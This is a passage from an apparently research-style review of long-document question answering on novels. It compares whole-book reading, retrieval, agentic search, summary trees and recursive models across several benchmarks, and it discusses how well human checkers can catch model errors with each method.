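| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 | 85.0 |

ReadAgent scored 90.3% and used an average of 86,000 tokens per question. Its score was 4.4 points higher than ordered retrieval with 5,000 tokens and 2.8 points lower than ordered retrieval with 30,000. A study that tested only one retrieval budget could have found either method better. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, ordered retrieval scored highest with 10,000 tokens and declined with more.

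In this experiment, simple retrieval is RAPTOR without the summaries, so the gap between those two columns shows the effect of adding summaries. The summaries lowered the score at every budget, probably because they took up space that original text could have filled. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, which may have put RAPTOR at a disadvantage. But RAPTOR also trailed by 2.2 points at 30,000 tokens when GPT-4o-mini answered the questions.

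Laitenberger and colleagues could run the whole-text condition only on QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, because the other documents were too long for the model. With the complete text, GPT-4o scored 91.2%, compared with 87.4% for ReadAgent and at most 84.9% for RAPTOR. A retrieval budget of 8,000 tokens covers nearly all of such a text, so simple and ordered retrieval then differ mainly in the order of the pieces. Simple retrieval scored 85.9% and ordered retrieval 90.4%, so shuffling a text seems to lower the score by four or five points even when almost nothing is missing.

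On NarrativeQA, with GPT-4o-mini answering, ordered retrieval scored 22.5 on ROUGE-L, ReadAgent 21.4 and RAPTOR 18.2. Laitenberger and colleagues write that ordered retrieval did better than ReadAgent with a third of the tokens. At that budget, however, ordered retrieval led by 0.3 points on ROUGE-L and trailed by 0.2 on METEOR, and differences this small mean little on either measure.

### Whole novels in one input

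In *SagaScale*, Du and colleagues compared reading the whole book at once with simple retrieval and agentic search, but not with a summary tree. The novels average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese.

The averages depend on whether novels too long for a model count as failures. If they do, whole-book reading averages 27.7%, simple retrieval 48.1% and agentic search 55.8%. If each model is tested only on novels it can read whole, whole-book reading leads with 62.4%, against 51.5% for simple retrieval and 58.0% for agentic search. The first set is relevant to someone who has to use a particular model on novels of any length, while the second is better for finding out whether splitting a book helps when a model could read all of it.

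The next table gives some of the results for novels that fit. The rows cover different sets of novels, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The last column shows how often the marking program could not find an answer because the model's output did not follow the required format.

| Model | Simple retrieval | Agentic search | Whole book | Unreadable whole-book answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
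| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 49.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 51.4 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 31.1 |

Du and colleagues report 14 such rows. Whole-book reading came first in seven, and in each of those at most 2.3% of its answers were unreadable. In six of the other seven, the share was between 12% and 31%. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, o1 was right in 75% of the whole-book answers that the program could read. That figure may overstate its accuracy, because the unreadable answers could have come from harder questions. Still, much of the apparent weakness of whole-book reading in these models may come from failing to follow an instruction placed beside a very long text, and a study could correct for that by marking the answers by hand.

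The token budgets also differed widely. Simple retrieval supplied three passages of 512 tokens, or about 1,500 tokens, and eight rounds of agentic search could supply at most 12,300. On ∞Bench, raising the budget from 1,500 to 30,000 tokens improved ordered retrieval by more than 17 points, so *SagaScale* probably underestimates what retrieval can do. But Du and colleagues wrote the questions from passages found by a search program, which may make the answers easier to find by searching.

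Under all three methods, accuracy fell as the novels got longer, and was 5 to 7 points lower on the full set than on the novels under 128,000 tokens. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy was about the same at every length when it was given whole novels.

### Finding facts and joining them

Gupta and colleagues varied the length of the text and the number of paragraphs that a question in *NovelHopQA* draws on. The table shows the average accuracy of seven models. The retrieved passages totaled about 2,500 tokens and came from the entire novel.

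| Paragraphs needed | Source paragraphs only | 64,000-token excerpt | 128,000-token excerpt | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 43.8 |

Doubling the length of the excerpt lowered accuracy by about 5 points, whether a question needed one paragraph or four. Accuracy was about 13 points lower on questions that needed four paragraphs than on those that needed one, at either length, but only one point lower when the models received just the source paragraphs. For these questions, the main difficulty therefore seems to have been finding the right paragraphs in a long text rather than combining them, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that reasoning in several steps remains a core challenge.

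Decomposition could still help, because a method that reliably supplied the right four paragraphs could score up to 24 points higher than reading the 128,000-token excerpt. The retrieval method tested here fell far short of that, but it supplied only a fiftieth as much text and had to search a text longer than the excerpt.

Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, found a larger gap on NovelQA. They cut the novels to fit the models and kept the 1,035 questions that could still be answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 90.1% of the questions about a single passage and 56.7% of those that draw on several. Many of the multi-passage questions ask how often something happens, so the gap may partly reflect trouble with counting. Counting also suits decomposition, since a model can count within each part of the book and a program can add up the counts.

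### Newer models and recursive readers

*War and Peace* has about 753,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepts 1.05 million, according to *You don't need long context* by Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026). They tested whether models should use that much context. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 received each input in full. In the other, the models used ordinary command-line tools to read parts of the text from a file. If a conversation grew too long, the model condensed it into notes and continued from those.

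Across seven tests on long inputs, selective reading changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by +1.0 to +30.9. Belcak and colleagues estimate that it was always at least 4 times cheaper, and up to 233 times cheaper. Several of the tests far exceed Opus 4.5's limit of 200,000 tokens, so some of its largest gains may come from inputs that didn't fit, as in *SagaScale*.

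None of the seven tests consists only of questions about novels. The models usually read about the same amount however long the document was, which suggests that most questions depended on a small part of it. A question about how a marriage fails over forty chapters would require more reading, because a model can't search for scenes whose importance it doesn't yet recognize.

In the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, a model writes code that can send pieces of a text to other model calls. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in which GPT-5 sorts a list of about 131,000 tokens. These calls raised the score from 36 to 56 in the original experiment, but only from 50.5 to 53.0 in the repetition. The test has only 50 items, so results can easily differ by several points between runs, but a benefit that shrinks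 from 20 points to 2.5 is poor evidence for recursion.

Alizadeh and colleagues also found that for texts under 131,000 tokens, recursive reading often did worse than giving the model the full text. Recursive reading helped more with computer code and structured data than with questions about documents or long dialogues, which depend more on understanding the text as a whole. Novels are probably similar to documents in this respect.

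Alizadeh and colleagues' own method does not require recursive calls. The model attempts each question eight times, and the program selects one answer based on how well the answers agree, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. On the 131,000-token list, this scored 60.7 without any calls to other models. The paper compares methods over equal time, but the eight attempts run in parallel, so this method can use roughly eight times as much computing. A fairer comparison would give the recursive method eight attempts and a majority vote.

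These systems are also less recursive than their name suggests. By default, the model calls can't make further calls, so there is only one level of splitting. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) adds a second level, but tests it on the same kind of list and on finding a single fact in a long text. By comparison, a summary tree for an average-length novel has four levels.

### Accuracy and checking are different goals

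For someone who only wants answers, decomposition is worth using only if it matches whole-book reading in accuracy or costs less. The evidence so far favors reading the whole book when a novel fits in a strong model's context window, although no study described here tested a good summary tree with the same model and a comparable budget.

The less accurate method can be better for supervising a model if its errors are easier to catch. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from the whole book, and a person who hasn't read it catches 2 of the 20 wrong answers. With a tree of summaries, the model answers only 70 correctly, but the person can consult the summaries and catches 21 of the 30 wrong answers. That leaves 9 undetected errors, compared with 18 when the model reads the whole book.

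Wu and colleagues claim that a person with the tree can trace an isolated fact back to the original text and use the lower-level summaries to write their own summary quickly. They looked through the trees to judge whether GPT-3 was summarizing the BookSum novels from memory, and concluded that the summaries mostly followed the books, which they couldn't have learned from an accuracy score. But this was an informal inspection by people who knew the system well, and it doesn't show how many errors an outsider would catch or how long it would take.

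A rough calculation suggests that the time saved depends on how the person checks the claims in a summary. At the speed of Wu and colleagues' labelers, tracing one claim down through an average tree takes about 26 minutes of reading. A summary in FABLES had about 24 claims, so tracing each one separately would take around 10 hours, not much less than the 12 it takes to read the book. Reading every summary in the tree once and then one passage per claim would take about 4.5 hours. Checking a random sample of five claims would take about two hours, even if the person traced each one separately.

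The best measured evidence comes from Metropolitansky and Larson's test, in which a model checker did better with tracing than with retrieval. People may not benefit in the same way, especially if a fluent summary makes them trust a false statement in the summary above it.

Other methods besides a tree of summaries can help a person check an answer. A model that reads the whole book can quote the passages that support its answer, which a person can read in a few minutes, and an agent leaves a list of its searches and results. Quotations are less useful for catching omissions, because a model won't quote a scene it overlooked, while someone browsing a tree might still come across it. A person could also use a tree to check an answer that didn't come from it, by taking the more accurate whole-book answer and looking for contradictions in summaries that another model wrote. Wu and colleagues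 mention the possibility of training a single model to go directly from book to summary, but even if that worked perfectly, the tree would be worth keeping for checking.

### A results table for a new study

A new study could fill in the table below, using one model, the same recent novels and the same questions throughout.

| Condition | What the checker sees | Correct (%) | No usable answer (%) | Tokens per question | Errors caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Minutes per answer |
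|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | Answer and quoted passages | | | | | | |
| Retrieval | Answer and retrieved passages | | | | | | |
| Agentic search | Answer, searches and results | | | | | | |
| Summary tree | Answer, all summaries and the text below them | | | | | | |
| No book | Answer only | | | | | | |

"Correct" is the share of all questions answered correctly, as judged by people who have read the book. "No usable answer" counts novels that don't fit in the context window and answers in the wrong format, which are listed separately so that readers can recalculate the scores without them. "Tokens per question" includes an equal share of the tokens used to build a tree or prepare a search, and the study should state how many questions share them. Retrieval and agentic search need several rows each, with budgets from a few thousand tokens up to the length of the book.

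The last three columns come from checkers who have not read the book. "Errors caught" is the share of wrong answers they reject, "false alarms" is the share of correct answers they reject, and the minutes include all the reading they do. The no-book row shows how many errors people catch only because an answer sounds implausible. Each checker should see a question in only one condition, since the passages shown in one condition would reveal the answer in another.

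The methods will also make different mistakes, some easier to spot than others. To compare the aids themselves, experimenters should use one fixed set of right and wrong answers and give some checkers the quotations, others the search record and others the tree to judge them with. Otherwise, the tree could appear to help checkers only because the method that produces it makes more obvious errors.
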